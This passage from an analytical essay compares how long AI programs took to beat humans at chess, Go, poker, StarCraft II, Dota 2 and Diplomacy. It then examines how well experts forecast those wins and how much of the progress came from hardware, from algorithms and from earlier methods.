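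This objection has limits, because the laboratories could not be sure of winning the games they chose. When DeepMind released the StarCraft II environment in 2017, its own learning programs made no significant progress on the full game. OpenAI publicly announced its attempt at The International in 2018, then lost both of its matches. The laboratories may have expected to win eventually, but their early results gave them little reason to think it would take only two or three years.

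Calendar time also doesn't show how many people were working on a problem. Researchers worked on chess and checkers from the beginning. According to Robbins, in *The Games AIs Play*, four of the ten people who attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting, where the field got its name, published work on game-playing programs. Poker, however, was neglected for much of its forty years. In 1998 Billings and colleagues wrote that computing scientists had done surprisingly little work on it, and that success at chess and checkers had caused researchers to overlook other interesting games. Bowling and colleagues, at the same university, point out that Polaris beat professionals seventeen years after Chinook first won a game against the checkers champion, and say that poker's slow progress was not for lack of effort. That is fair for the years after 2003.

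### Comparing like with like

The best way to handle late start dates is to use the same kind of start for every game. The next table uses three kinds of start, all with the most commonly cited victory as the end date. The first is the start of the winning group's own project, which for poker is 2005, when Libratus's co-developer Tuomas Sandholm and a colleague solved Rhode Island hold'em.

| Game and end date | Years from first proposal or program | Years from first regular contests between programs | Years from start of winning group's project |
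|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1997 | 47 | 27 | 8 to 12 |
| Go, 2016 | 48 | 32 | About 2 |
| Heads-up no-limit poker, 2017 | Over 40 | 11 | About 12 |
| StarCraft II, 2019 | 16 | 9 | About 3 |
| Dota 2 (restricted), 2019 | About 2½ | No such contests | About 2½ |
| Diplomacy, 2022 | About 34 | About 20 | About 3 |

All four later games took less time than chess to go from the first proposal or program to machine victory. The difference is small for poker and depends on exactly when research began. It is large for StarCraft II and Dota 2, but those games were too new to have long histories.

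The later games also took less time when counted from the first regular contests, and by a clearer margin. Poker programs needed eleven years and StarCraft programs nine, compared with 27 for chess and 32 for Go. But contests began at different stages of progress. The chess programs of 1970 played like average club members at best, whereas limit poker programs beat professionals only two years after their first competition. This difference in starting points explains part of poker's shorter time, and AI Impacts' measure tries to avoid the problem.

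The lengths of the winning groups' own projects don't follow the order in which machines won the games. Poker took as long as the upper estimate for Deep Blue. Go, an old game with no hidden information, took about two years, roughly the same as StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Diplomacy. If progress really did accelerate, the change seems to have come with the projects of the mid-2010s and to have included Go, so it doesn't look specific to games with hidden cards or many players.

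All these projects also built on earlier work. AlphaGo relied on Monte Carlo tree search, a method of exploring promising moves by sampling, which had transformed computer Go after 2006. The British Go Association records that programs using it had beaten a top professional with a four-stone handicap by 2012. DeepMind's two years and IBM's eight were each the last stage of a much longer effort.

Six games is also a small sample. Chess and Go took the longest of the six, measured in years from the first proposal. If the order were random, two particular games would take the top two places about 7% of the time. That is suggestive, but poker would have taken longer than both if its first program turned out to date from 1967. The games aren't independent either, since DeepMind achieved two of the victories and Noam Brown worked on both Libratus and Cicero.

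Older games weaken the pattern further. The first published Scrabble program dates from 1977, and by 1998 the program Maven was beating some of the strongest players in North America. Strong Othello programs appeared in the early 1980s, and Buro's program beat the world champion 6–0 in 1997. The Scrabble challenge lasted about 21 years and the Othello challenge about 15, and both ended within about a year of Deep Blue's win over Kasparov.

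## Evidence from forecasts: what experts expected

Diplomacy took about 34 years from the first program to Cicero, but expert-level play still arrived sooner than expected. A detailed forecast from 2021 put it three years later than Cicero's league games. In chess, by contrast, machine victory came almost thirty years after the deadline in the best-known early forecast.

### Solving "full-scale poker"

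In 1997 the computer scientists Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer wrote that they were "nowhere close to being able to solve huge games such as full-scale poker" and probably never would be. Bowling and colleagues quoted this about seventeen years later when they announced their solution of heads-up limit hold'em, which makes the forecast look plainly wrong.

Koller and Pfeffer had good reason to know how hard the problem was, because they had just made a large advance on it. Their *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games* (1995) presented Gala, a program that takes a short description of a game's rules and calculates optimal strategies for the game. Gala included the first practical algorithm for calculating them, based on the sequence form.

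Pena (1999), in *Koller and Pfeffer's work*, quotes the 1997 passage at greater length. Gala could solve two-player poker with a three-card deck, or with an eleven-card deck and five cards each. These games had tens of thousands of nodes, or possible situations. Koller and Pfeffer's example of a full-scale game was five-card draw, in which players may exchange some of their private cards. It has more than 10²⁵ nodes, roughly 10²⁰ times as many as the games Gala could solve.

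Heads-up limit hold'em has about 3 × 10¹⁷ states, making it roughly thirty million times smaller than their example. Billings and colleagues had applied the phrase "full-scale poker" to two-player Texas hold'em in 2003, and Bowling and colleagues call the limit version one example of it. If the phrase means any poker game that people actually play, the forecast was wrong. But five-card draw and heads-up no-limit hold'em both appear to remain unsolved.

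The forecast was also about solving poker, not beating people at it. Polaris beat professionals in 2008 without coming close to solving the game, and the 1997 passage doesn't rule out such a win.

The weakest part of the forecast was the word "ever". Koller and Pfeffer thought their algorithms were already fairly efficient for the size of the tree, so they saw the size itself as the obstacle. But CFR later handled trees of the same size with much less memory. Between Rhode Island hold'em in 2005 and Cepheus, the largest solved poker game grew from 3.9 million decision points to 1.38 × 10¹³, after allowing for symmetries. It grew by a factor of 3.5 million, doubling about every five months. Nobody could have been expected to foresee CFR in 1997, but ruling out a solution for good required confidence that no similar advance would occur.

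### The 2016 survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey that collected forecasts with probabilities attached to dates. The survey went to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 responded between 3 May and 28 June 2016. Each respondent saw a random four of 32 tasks, so only a few dozen people considered any one game. The tasks did not include Dota 2 or Diplomacy.

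In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the StarCraft II task was to beat the best human players at least half the time, "given a video of the screen". The poker task was to play "well enough to win the World Series of Poker". The Go task was to defeat the best players after training on only as many games as those players had played. A task counted as "feasible" once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

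Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found when the average reached 50%. The dates in the table are calculated from the middle of the survey period.

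| Task | Respondents | Combined forecast (50% chance) | Median time to a 50% chance, first half | Median chance within ten years, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 24 | 6 years, or mid-2022 | 5 years | 70% |
| Poker | 37 | 3.6 years, or about the start of 2020 | 3 years | 70% |
| Go with limited training | 42 | 17.6 years, or about the start of 2034 | 8.5 years | 10% |

The last two columns clearly disagree for Go, though they should match because both questions ask about the same belief. The typical person in the first half gave a 50% chance of success within 8.5 years, while the typical person in the second gave a 10% chance within ten years and 25% within twenty. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found the same effect in a 2023 survey and could not say which kind of question gives more accurate answers. Each combined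 date is therefore a compromise between the answers of two groups who were asked the same thing in different ways.

The forecast also depends on how the answers are combined. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the 2016 data by taking the median of the parameters that describe each person's curve, which reduces the influence of extreme answers. This moved the poker forecast to the middle of 2021. Pluribus, published in July 2019, was therefore about two years early by this forecast and about six months early by the original one.

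The difference was larger for the task of outplaying professional testers on all Atari video games. The original method gave a forecast of early 2025, and the new one gave late 2033. Zhang and colleagues consider that DeepMind achieved this task in March 2020, so the respondents were too pessimistic by about five years under the original method and by more than thirteen under the new one.

### How the wording decides the score

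Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, gave a 50% chance that an AI system would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018. AlphaStar beat the professional player TLO less than three weeks before that deadline, although the public did not hear of it until January 2019.

The survey's StarCraft task required much more. AlphaStar read lists of units and their properties from the game's software instead of video, and no published match appears to show a program beating the best players under fair conditions. Taken literally, the task was still unmet in October 2026, more than four years after the combined forecast. Zhang and colleagues also declined to count AlphaStar because it had not beaten the very best players, but they mistakenly described it as using video input.

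However, the survey asked about feasibility, which is harder to observe than a victory. DeepMind ended its public attempts to beat top StarCraft II players in 2019. It might have met the full condition with another year of work, which would mean the respondents were too pessimistic, but there is no way to check. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2019 survey by asking when someone would achieve each task and make the result public.

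The poker question is ambiguous for different reasons. The World Series of Poker is a festival of tournaments, and its main event draws thousands of entrants. Luck matters so much that a capable amateur can win, so "well enough to win" might describe a program far below the top professionals. Tournament players also have to manage stacks that grow and shrink, whereas Pluribus and its opponents started every hand with the same number of chips. Zhang and colleagues count Pluribus as meeting the condition, which is reasonable if the question was about general poker skill, but Pluribus never played a tournament.

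If heads-up play counts, the relevant result is instead Libratus's win in January 2017, about eight months after the survey. By the survey's definition, the task would then have been feasible already when people answered, and the forecast would be more than three years too late.

The Go forecast is the easiest to misread. Respondents were predicting when a program could beat a Go champion with about one two-thousandth of AlphaGo's practice, not when a machine would first beat one, since AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol two months before the survey began. Respondents read that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had probably played 50,000 in his life. No published program appears to have won with so little practice by October 2026, but the combined forecast was for 2034.

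The respondents were too optimistic about at least one other game. They gave a program even odds of outplaying the best people at new levels of Angry Birds, a catapult game about knocking down towers, within three years. This was the earliest of the 32 forecasts, but no program had done it when Zhang and colleagues wrote in June 2022. They suggest that the task may have been feasible but that no large laboratory had made the effort, since academic groups with less computing power had won most of the annual competitions. Respondents were told to ignore whether a laboratory would choose to attempt a task, but the public record of victories depends on that choice.

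Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, tried to grade the survey's forecasts for narrow tasks together. He used the Brier score, which is the average of

(forecast probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The respondents scored 0.21. By Levermore's count they had expected nine tasks to be feasible by March 2023, and ten were.

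Levermore calls this a fairly good job, though it is only a little better than answering 50% every time. The forecasts do not seem to have been badly skewed in one direction, since stretching all the predicted times by half would have worsened the score to 0.26, and shortening them by the same factor, to 0.29. The grades depend on judgements that Levermore admits were somewhat subjective. Two days after publishing, he changed his verdicts on StarCraft and one other task, which worsened the score from 0.19 to 0.21 and removed a third of the respondents' advantage over constant answers of 50%.

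### Diplomacy in a 2021 scenario

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, published a year-by-year story of how AI might develop up to 2026. In his entry for 2025, programs play Diplomacy as well as human experts after years of gradual improvement. He imagined a large pretrained model as one component of a bigger system, which is broadly how Cicero worked.

Kokotajlo had expected a wait of about four years, but Meta announced Cicero after fifteen months, in November 2022. When a reader told him about it, he conceded that AI seemed to be moving a bit faster than he had expected, both in general and in Diplomacy.

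Kokotajlo's concession was perhaps a little generous, since Cicero's league allowed only five minutes for each round of negotiation. A scenario also gives one date for each event without a probability, so readers can't tell from it alone how surprised he should have been. He may have considered 2022 quite possible when he wrote 2025.

### Early predictions for chess and Go

In the most famous forecast about chess, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world champion within ten years unless the rules barred it from competing. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 39 years later, but did not take the title.

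Other AI researchers made a similar mistake a decade later. In 1968 the Scottish chess champion David Levy bet John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. Several other researchers later joined McCarthy's side. Levy won the bet in 1978 by defeating Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the time.

With Go, people erred in the other direction, expecting machine victory too late. Shortly after Deep Blue's victory in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen Go player, told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat humans at the game. It took nineteen years. Specialists in computer Go were too cautious as well. In May 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading Go program Crazy Stone, told *Wired* that it would take perhaps ten years, adding that he didn't like to make predictions. AlphaGo beat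 Lee Sedol 22 months later. Coulom's guess may have been sensible for the methods Go programs used at the time, but deep neural networks soon changed those methods.

### What so few forecasts can show

In the most recent cases, machines mostly won sooner than people had predicted shortly beforehand. They won earlier than Coulom predicted for Go, the survey predicted for poker and Kokotajlo predicted for Diplomacy. StarCraft II fits this pattern only under the looser wording. For Dota 2, there is little evidence beyond Irpan's view in August 2017 that the methods of the time could not solve the five-against-five game, and OpenAI Five beat OG only under restricted rules.

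Three early results are weak evidence that experts were too cautious. If we treat each forecast as the date by which the event had a 50% chance of happening, perfectly calibrated forecasters would see three independent events all come early one time in eight. These events weren't independent, because better neural networks and cheaper computing helped with several of the games. Anyone who underestimated that progress would have been wrong about more than one.

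The famous single forecasts are also a biased sample. People still repeat Simon and Newell's prediction and Hut's because they missed by decades, while a poker forecast that missed by months attracts little attention. The cases suggest no constant bias in either direction, since early AI researchers expected too much of chess programs and later observers expected too little of Go programs.

Most of the survey's respondents were also not expert forecasters. They were machine learning researchers, and probably few of them had followed computer poker or StarCraft closely. Grace, Stewart and colleagues caution that expertise in AI research does not imply skill at predicting its progress. A win that came earlier than forecast may therefore tell us more about gaps in the forecasters' knowledge than about how hard the game was.

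## Evidence on causes: why later games might take less time than chess

Researchers who took up StarCraft II or Dota 2 in the 2010s had faster computers, better algorithms and more money than the first chess programmers. Their late start explains much of why machines seem to have taken less time to master these games, but not which of these advantages mattered. The most useful evidence on that comes from records of how much computation each program used and from experiments that run new chess programs on old computers.

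### Computing power

When Alan Turing devised a procedure for playing chess, no computer could run it, so someone had to work out each move by hand. This took 15 to 30 minutes, even though the procedure looked only two moves ahead. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) cites an estimate that a 2017 computer would need less than five milliseconds. It also reports that the computing power used by leading chess programs grew about 100 million times between 1957 and 2019, or 38% a year on average. Chess took 47 years partly because researchers had to wait for adequate computers, and projects that began in the 2010s did not have to repeat that wait.

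The later projects' computing use is hard to compare because researchers report it in different units. Poker researchers count core-hours, the hours of work by a single processor core. OpenAI uses petaflop/s-days, each equal to a million billion arithmetic operations a second for a whole day. The last column of the table converts the poker figures, assuming that a core does ten billion useful operations a second. The true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

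| Program | Computation before the match | Petaflop/s-days, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Cepheus, 2015 | 900 core-years, or 7.9 million core-hours | 3 |
| Libratus, 2017 | 15 million core-hours, or 1,700 core-years | 6 |
| Pluribus, 2019 | 12,400 core-hours, or 1.4 core-years | 0.005 |
| AlphaStar, 2019 | 12 programs × 32 chips × 44 days, or 46 chip-years | Up to about 1,700 |
| OpenAI Five, 2019 | 770 petaflop/s-days | 770 |

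The AlphaStar conversion assumes each of Google's chips peaks at about 100 trillion operations a second. Training never keeps chips fully busy, so the real total was lower. OpenAI's figure covers computation for the neural network but not for running the game. Deep Blue isn't in the table because it did most of its computation during the match.

Pluribus is the clearest evidence that hardware doesn't explain all the progress. It appeared two years after Libratus and played six-player rather than two-player poker, yet it took about 1/1,200 as much computation to prepare. During play it used 28 cores, compared with 1,400 for Libratus. If faster computers had been the main source of progress, Pluribus should have used more computation than Libratus. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) attributes the result mainly to a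 new search method that looks only a limited distance ahead.

The 12,400 core-hours cover only the calculation of Pluribus's final blueprint strategy, so they understate the work needed to develop the program. Tuomas Sandholm's group had studied poker for more than 16 years, and Pluribus incorporated large parts of the group's earlier technology and code. But those years of work mostly required people and ideas, which supports the view that machine victory in poker depended on better algorithms.

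A rough calculation suggests that a well-funded laboratory might have been able to prepare Pluribus within a few years of Deep Blue's win in 1997, if anyone had known the method. Thompson and colleagues treat processor chips as about 100 times better around 2016 than in 1997. If the same ratio applies to a single core, preparing Pluribus would have taken 1.24 million processor-hours in 1997. A machine with 480 processors, the number of chess chips in Deep Blue, could have finished in about 15 weeks. Memory might have been a bigger obstacle, since Brown and Sandholm report that preparing Pluribus took almost 512 gigabytes, an enormous amount in 1997.

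Dota 2 is a very different case. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 did about a trillion operations a second, so OpenAI Five's 770 petaflop/s-days would have taken it

770,000 days ≈ 2,100 years.

Even Rerun, the stronger successor that OpenAI trained with about a fifth of the computation, would have needed around 400 years. A much more efficient method might exist, as one did for poker. But nobody in the 1990s could have used the method that beat OG, and the same is probably true of AlphaStar's.

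Limit poker lies between these cases. The largest solved poker game grew by a factor of about 3.5 million between Rhode Island hold'em in 2005 and the limit game that Cepheus solved. Moore's law, the tendency for the number of components on a chip to double about every two years, would account for a factor of a little over 20. The rest came from CFR and CFR+, compression, and a larger budget. Hardware still mattered, since Cepheus needed a cluster of 4,800 cores for more than two months, but the algorithms brought the problem down to a size that a university could handle.

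### Modern chess programs on old computers

Deep Blue ran on 30 linked IBM processors with 480 custom chess chips and examined about 200 million positions a second. A modern program needs to examine far fewer to play as well. The forum user hippke (2020) tested this in *Measuring hardware overhang* with Stockfish 8, a leading program from 2016 without a neural network. "Hardware overhang" means that enough computing power already exists for a task, but the available algorithms don't use it well.

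hippke slowed Stockfish by limiting how many positions it could examine, then measured its strength in games against other versions of itself and older programs. hippke matched each limit to the speed of a historical computer and concluded that Stockfish would have reached Kasparov's rating of about 2850 on a 486 home computer from 1994, three years before IBM did so with a supercomputer.

A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), used a clearer method and published more of the numbers. hippke started from Stockfish 8's rating on a known computer and repeatedly halved its thinking time. At each step the slower version played the faster one, and hippke added up the rating differences to build a complete scale. The table gives part of that scale.

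| Positions examined per move | Rating |
|---|---|
| 17,476,000 | 3302 |
| 1,092,000 | 3205 |
| 136,500 | 2977 |
| 68,300 | 2802 |
| 17,100 | 2439 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

Stockfish reaches Kasparov's level by searching around 80,000 positions a move, a number Deep Blue searched in less than a thousandth of a second. The two counts aren't equivalent, because the programs do different work on each position, but that can't explain such a large gap. Most of it must come from Stockfish choosing better which moves to examine and evaluating the resulting positions more accurately.

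The follow-up used speeds measured on real processors instead of general speed ratings, which moved the date from 1994 to 1997. Ordinary home-computer programs reached Kasparov's level in about 2006, so better software made a difference of roughly ten years.

The published numbers, however, allow for an earlier date. Players in the 1997 match had an average of three minutes for each of their first 40 moves. According to hippke's list of benchmarks, a 386 computer from 1989 ran Stockfish at about 1,000 positions a second, which gives 180,000 positions in three minutes, more than twice the number needed. A 1995 Pentium would have needed 13 seconds a move. hippke warns that the speeds assigned to years before 2000 could be wrong by a factor of a few, and that old machines had much less memory than the test allowed. At most, this experiment can support a date between the end of the 1980s and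 1997.

Two further problems affect the date in opposite directions. Testing a program against its own earlier or slower versions tends to exaggerate rating differences, so Stockfish may lose less strength on a slow computer than the table suggests, which would make the date earlier. The scale also starts from a rating earned against other programs, and 2850 on such a list may not mean the same as 2850 among grandmasters, which could make the date later.

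These dates are for home computers, and IBM had much more computing power than that. hippke estimates that modern algorithms are worth a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. At the 38% annual growth that Thompson and colleagues found, chess programs took about 14 years to gain a factor of 100 and 21 years to gain 1,000. Moving Deep Blue's win back by that much puts it between 1976 and 1983.

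Chess would then have taken 26 to 33 years from Shannon's paper instead of 47. That is close to Diplomacy's 34 years but well above the 16 years for real-time strategy games. The 26-year figure is probably too low, because hippke found that the advantage of modern software shrinks on very slow machines, where no algorithm can do much. The calculation also assumes that someone in 1976 already had Stockfish's algorithms.

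### How much of the progress came from hardware

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, used historical records to estimate how much of the improvement in chess programs came from hardware. The programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and hardware could account for roughly half of that gain, though Grace describes the estimates behind this share as "very noisy".

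Grace describes tests from the 1970s in which the developer of the chess machine Belle played versions of it against each other that differed only in how many moves ahead they looked. Each extra level of search added about 200 points for programs rated between 1400 and 2000, but less above that. David Levy and Monty Newborn estimated that a program needed six times the speed to search one level deeper, and argued that the improvement in chess programs from 1978 to 1989 matched 200 points per level. Grace finds this implausible because it would mean that hardware explained all of the improvement and that eleven years of work on software added nothing.

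For Go, Grace used two studies that gave the same program different amounts of computing power. In the middle of the range, doubling it added about 100 rating points, enough to win roughly 65% of games against the version with half as much. The benefit shrank with each doubling. Go programs had improved by about one handicap stone a year for three decades, and she concludes that hardware could again explain around half of that improvement. Her estimate predates AlphaGo, so it leaves out the period when neural networks transformed the game.

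Thompson and colleagues reached a much higher figure for chess. They fitted a straight line between the ratings of 31 programs from 1957 to 2019 and the logarithm of their computing power. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points, and computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings. They attribute the remaining 12% to other causes, such as better algorithms. In Go, with 104 observations since 1990, a tenfold increase was associated with 246 more points, but computing power accounted for only 49% of the variation.

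The 88% figure almost certainly overstates hardware's contribution, because the method can't separate the effects of two causes that grow together. Suppose hardware and software each added exactly 25 points a year. A graph of ratings against computing power would then be a perfect straight line, and computing power would appear to explain 100% of the variation, although it had caused only half of the improvement.

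Thompson and colleagues reply that their causal claim doesn't rely on statistics alone, because engineers have established by experiment that more computing power improves performance. That is true, and Deep Blue's designers planned their machine on the assumption that ten times the speed would add about 200 points. But this doesn't establish how much of the historical gain came from hardware, especially since the effect varies so much. In hippke's test, the top four doublings added 97 points in total, while four doublings near the bottom of the scale added about 900.

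A direct comparison of old and new programs gives software a lower share. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke played Stockfish 3, from 2013, against Stockfish 13, from 2021. The old version needed about 32 times as much computing power to play as well as the new one. Over the same eight years, a good home processor became about eight times faster. Software therefore contributed five doublings of effective computing power and hardware contributed three, which puts software's share at about 63%.

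hippke's own estimate, based on ratings, is that software explains 50% to 70% of the gain and hardware the rest. The games lasted 30 seconds or less, and the share might differ at a slower pace. The period is also a recent one, when Stockfish had many volunteer developers. In the early decades, when programs were slow enough for each doubling to add hundreds of points, hardware may well have contributed more. A split of about half and half for the whole history fits most of this evidence better than 88%, but it is only a rough estimate.

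### Methods carried over from earlier games

Chess programmers spent much of their time finding out which general approach worked. Hsu (1999) recalls in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that early programs tried to imitate human thinking. Chess research was more than 25 years old by the late 1970s, when a program called Chess 4.5 showed that relying on fast hardware might be more productive. Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, followed that approach.

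Later projects could start with methods that others had already tested. One is self-play, which Arthur Samuel used for checkers in the 1950s and TD-Gammon used for backgammon in the 1990s. Another is search during play, which poker researchers adapted to hidden cards. A third is the policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts a neural network directly to make successful actions more likely. The table shows which major programs relied on each method.

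| Program | Self-play in training | Search during play | Policy gradient | Human games or knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | No | Yes | No | Experts' chess knowledge |
| AlphaGo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Expert games |
| Libratus and Pluribus | Yes | Yes | No | No human games in training |
| OpenAI Five | Yes | No | Yes | Hand-set rewards and item rules |
| AlphaStar | Yes | No | Yes | 971,000 recorded games |
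| Cicero | Yes | Yes | No | 40,408 games with messages |

Like AlphaGo, which the same company had built earlier, AlphaStar first learned to imitate people and then improved through self-play. Pluribus reused code from the laboratory that built Libratus. Noam Brown worked on both poker programs and then helped build Cicero, which started from an existing language model.

The lengths of the projects fit this explanation fairly well. When Libratus won, the Carnegie Mellon group had studied poker for roughly fourteen years, and about twelve years had passed since it solved Rhode Island hold'em. Poker researchers had to invent most of their own methods during that time. DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta each took two to three years on StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Diplomacy, using methods that already existed in some form. DeepMind took only about two years on Go, but this also fits the explanation because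 AlphaGo inherited Monte Carlo tree search and advances in image recognition.

Inheriting earlier methods can't be the whole explanation, because the methods that worked on one game failed on the next. Ordinary chess search fails when cards are hidden. Plain self-play can cycle through strategies without improving in StarCraft II, and in Diplomacy it can teach a program conventions that people don't share. Each project had to solve at least one new problem, but it could build on earlier work and concentrate on that problem.

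### Sutton's argument for general methods

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, offers a broader explanation in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, "and by a large margin". Most researchers, he writes, plan as if their computing power will stay the same, which would make adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. But computing gets much cheaper over a period only slightly longer than a typical project, and a method that can use the extra power then overtakes one that can't.

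Chess is one of Sutton's main examples. He recalls that most computer chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game and were dismayed when a simpler approach based on massive, deep search beat Kasparov. If he is right, when machines win depends mainly on when computing becomes cheap enough for a general method, and only slightly on when people start work on a particular game. That would explain why machines won at several games within a few years of each other, even though work on those games began decades apart.

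Deep Blue supports this argument less well than Sutton suggests. The writer and physicist Michael Nielsen agrees that it was a triumph of search but says it was also a triumph of expert chess knowledge. Many of the features it used to judge positions came from experts' analysis of games that its predecessors had lost. He finds better support in DeepMind's later programs AlphaZero and MuZero, which had no hand-built features. AlphaZero taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi through self-play, and MuZero learned the same games plus 57 Atari video games.

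The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, objects that Sutton counts only part of the human work behind a learning system. Such a system may need less human knowledge of the game, but people still have to design the network, choose the training method and prepare the data. Brooks argues that every successful solution so far has required a great deal of human ingenuity.

The programs for StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Diplomacy mostly support Brooks's argument. In small experiments, AlphaStar learned little without human games. OpenAI's engineers set rewards and item purchases by hand, and Cicero's developers trained 16 classifiers to catch nonsensical messages. This work took skilled people a lot of time, although none of it was human strategy in the sense that Deep Blue's chess features were.

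Pluribus is harder to fit to Sutton's argument. It learned without human games, as he would expect, but a better algorithm reduced the computation it needed instead of using more. Sutton could reasonably reply that search is one of the general methods he recommends, and that he never claimed hardware was enough on its own. That reply would make his argument difficult to test against these games, because it would fit a win whether the program used a huge amount of computation or very little.

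### Money, staff, data and interfaces

Author lists give a rough idea of how many people worked on each program. Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu wrote the main technical account of Deep Blue. The Cepheus paper has four authors and the Pluribus paper has two. The papers on OpenAI Five and Cicero each have about 25, and the AlphaStar paper has more than 40. Other IBM employees also worked on Deep Blue, and authorship conventions have changed, but the StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Diplomacy programs clearly had larger research teams than the poker programs.

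Poker also shows that a large budget wasn't always necessary. Bowling and colleagues relied on public research grants and computing time from Canada's national and Québec's regional academic networks. The National Science Foundation and the Army Research Office supported Carnegie Mellon's work on Pluribus. Brown and Sandholm estimated that calculating Pluribus's blueprint would cost about $144 at cloud prices of the time. Paying the human opponents cost far more. According to Carnegie Mellon University, 13 professionals shared $50,000, and Ferguson and Elias received another $6,000 between them.

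StarCraft II and Dota 2 required companies that could run large numbers of chips for weeks or months. IBM had to design chips for Deep Blue that could only play chess. By contrast, OpenAI trained on graphics processors, which manufacturers had developed for video games and then improved for machine learning, and DeepMind used chips that Google had built for its own AI services. Part of the apparent speed of the later projects therefore came from investments unrelated to either game.

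Records of human games mattered much more for some games than for others. AlphaStar and Cicero learned from huge archives of online games that would not have existed twenty years earlier. The poker programs and OpenAI Five used no human games. A shortage of examples can't explain why chess took so long, because chess players had been writing down their games for centuries. Early chess programmers lacked the learning methods and computers to make full use of those records.

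Interfaces similarly help explain why work on the video games could go quickly once it began, but not why chess went slowly. Blizzard's 2017 software let programs read the state of StarCraft II and issue commands, and for Dota 2, OpenAI used an interface that Valve provided for computer-controlled players. Without such tools, researchers would have had to extract the same information from the screen. Chess never had this problem, since a program needs only the position of each piece.

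Easier sharing of ideas might have given later researchers a more general advantage, though its effect on the pace of progress in chess is unclear. Robert Houdart, who wrote the chess program Houdini, told ChessBase in 2013 that a programmer two decades earlier had to invent every part of a chess program, whereas he could study open programs and discussions online. Grace looked for a resulting acceleration in chess ratings and couldn't find one. The ratings rose steadily for decades, jumped in 2008 with the program Rybka 3, then barely moved until her report in 2013.

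### Causes that rose together

The attempts to separate the effects of hardware and software are all limited because each affects the other. Stockfish's developers test changes by playing thousands of fast games, because the effect of a single change is usually too small to detect in a few. Nobody could have done that on the computers of 1980. The experiment by hippke shows that old machines could have run a modern program, but not that anyone using them could have worked out how to write it.

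Software also changes to suit the computers available. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested measuring this with two matches. In the first, both programs run on the old computer, and the new one uses only as much computing power as it needs to match the old one. In the second, the new program runs on a modern computer, and the old one gets as much power as it needs to match it. He gave a hypothetical result in which the new program needs 1% of the old computer's power, but the old program needs 10,000 modern computers. Software would then be 100 times better by the first test and 10,000 times better by the second. Much of the difference would come from designing programs for bigger machines.

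hippke tried the second match with Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, which left no way to calculate how far behind Rebel was. The comparison of Stockfish 3 and 13 was a substitute that covered eight years instead of about 25.

Adaptation matters even more for neural networks. hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, which uses one, needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 on a slow machine. Leela did relatively better on faster hardware. It was also trained on modern computers, and the comparison leaves out the computing power used for that training. AlphaGo's algorithms were likewise only useful on hardware of roughly its generation, so it makes little sense to ask whether it won through better algorithms or better hardware.

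Even careful records can make it hard to separate two causes. In 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association switched to much faster computers for its ratings and added Rybka 3 at the same time. The top rating jumped, and from that list alone the whole jump looks like an effect of hardware. Grace could tell that the program was partly responsible only because two other rating lists, which had not changed computers, rose at about the same time.

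No such second record exists for the four later games. Cheap graphics processors, deep learning, company funding and large online archives all became available within about a decade, and each contributed to the growth of the others. Nobody appears to have tested a modern StarCraft II, Dota 2 or Diplomacy program within the hardware limits of an earlier period. The test would be easiest in poker, because Pluribus needed so little computing power, but Brown and Sandholm have not released its code.
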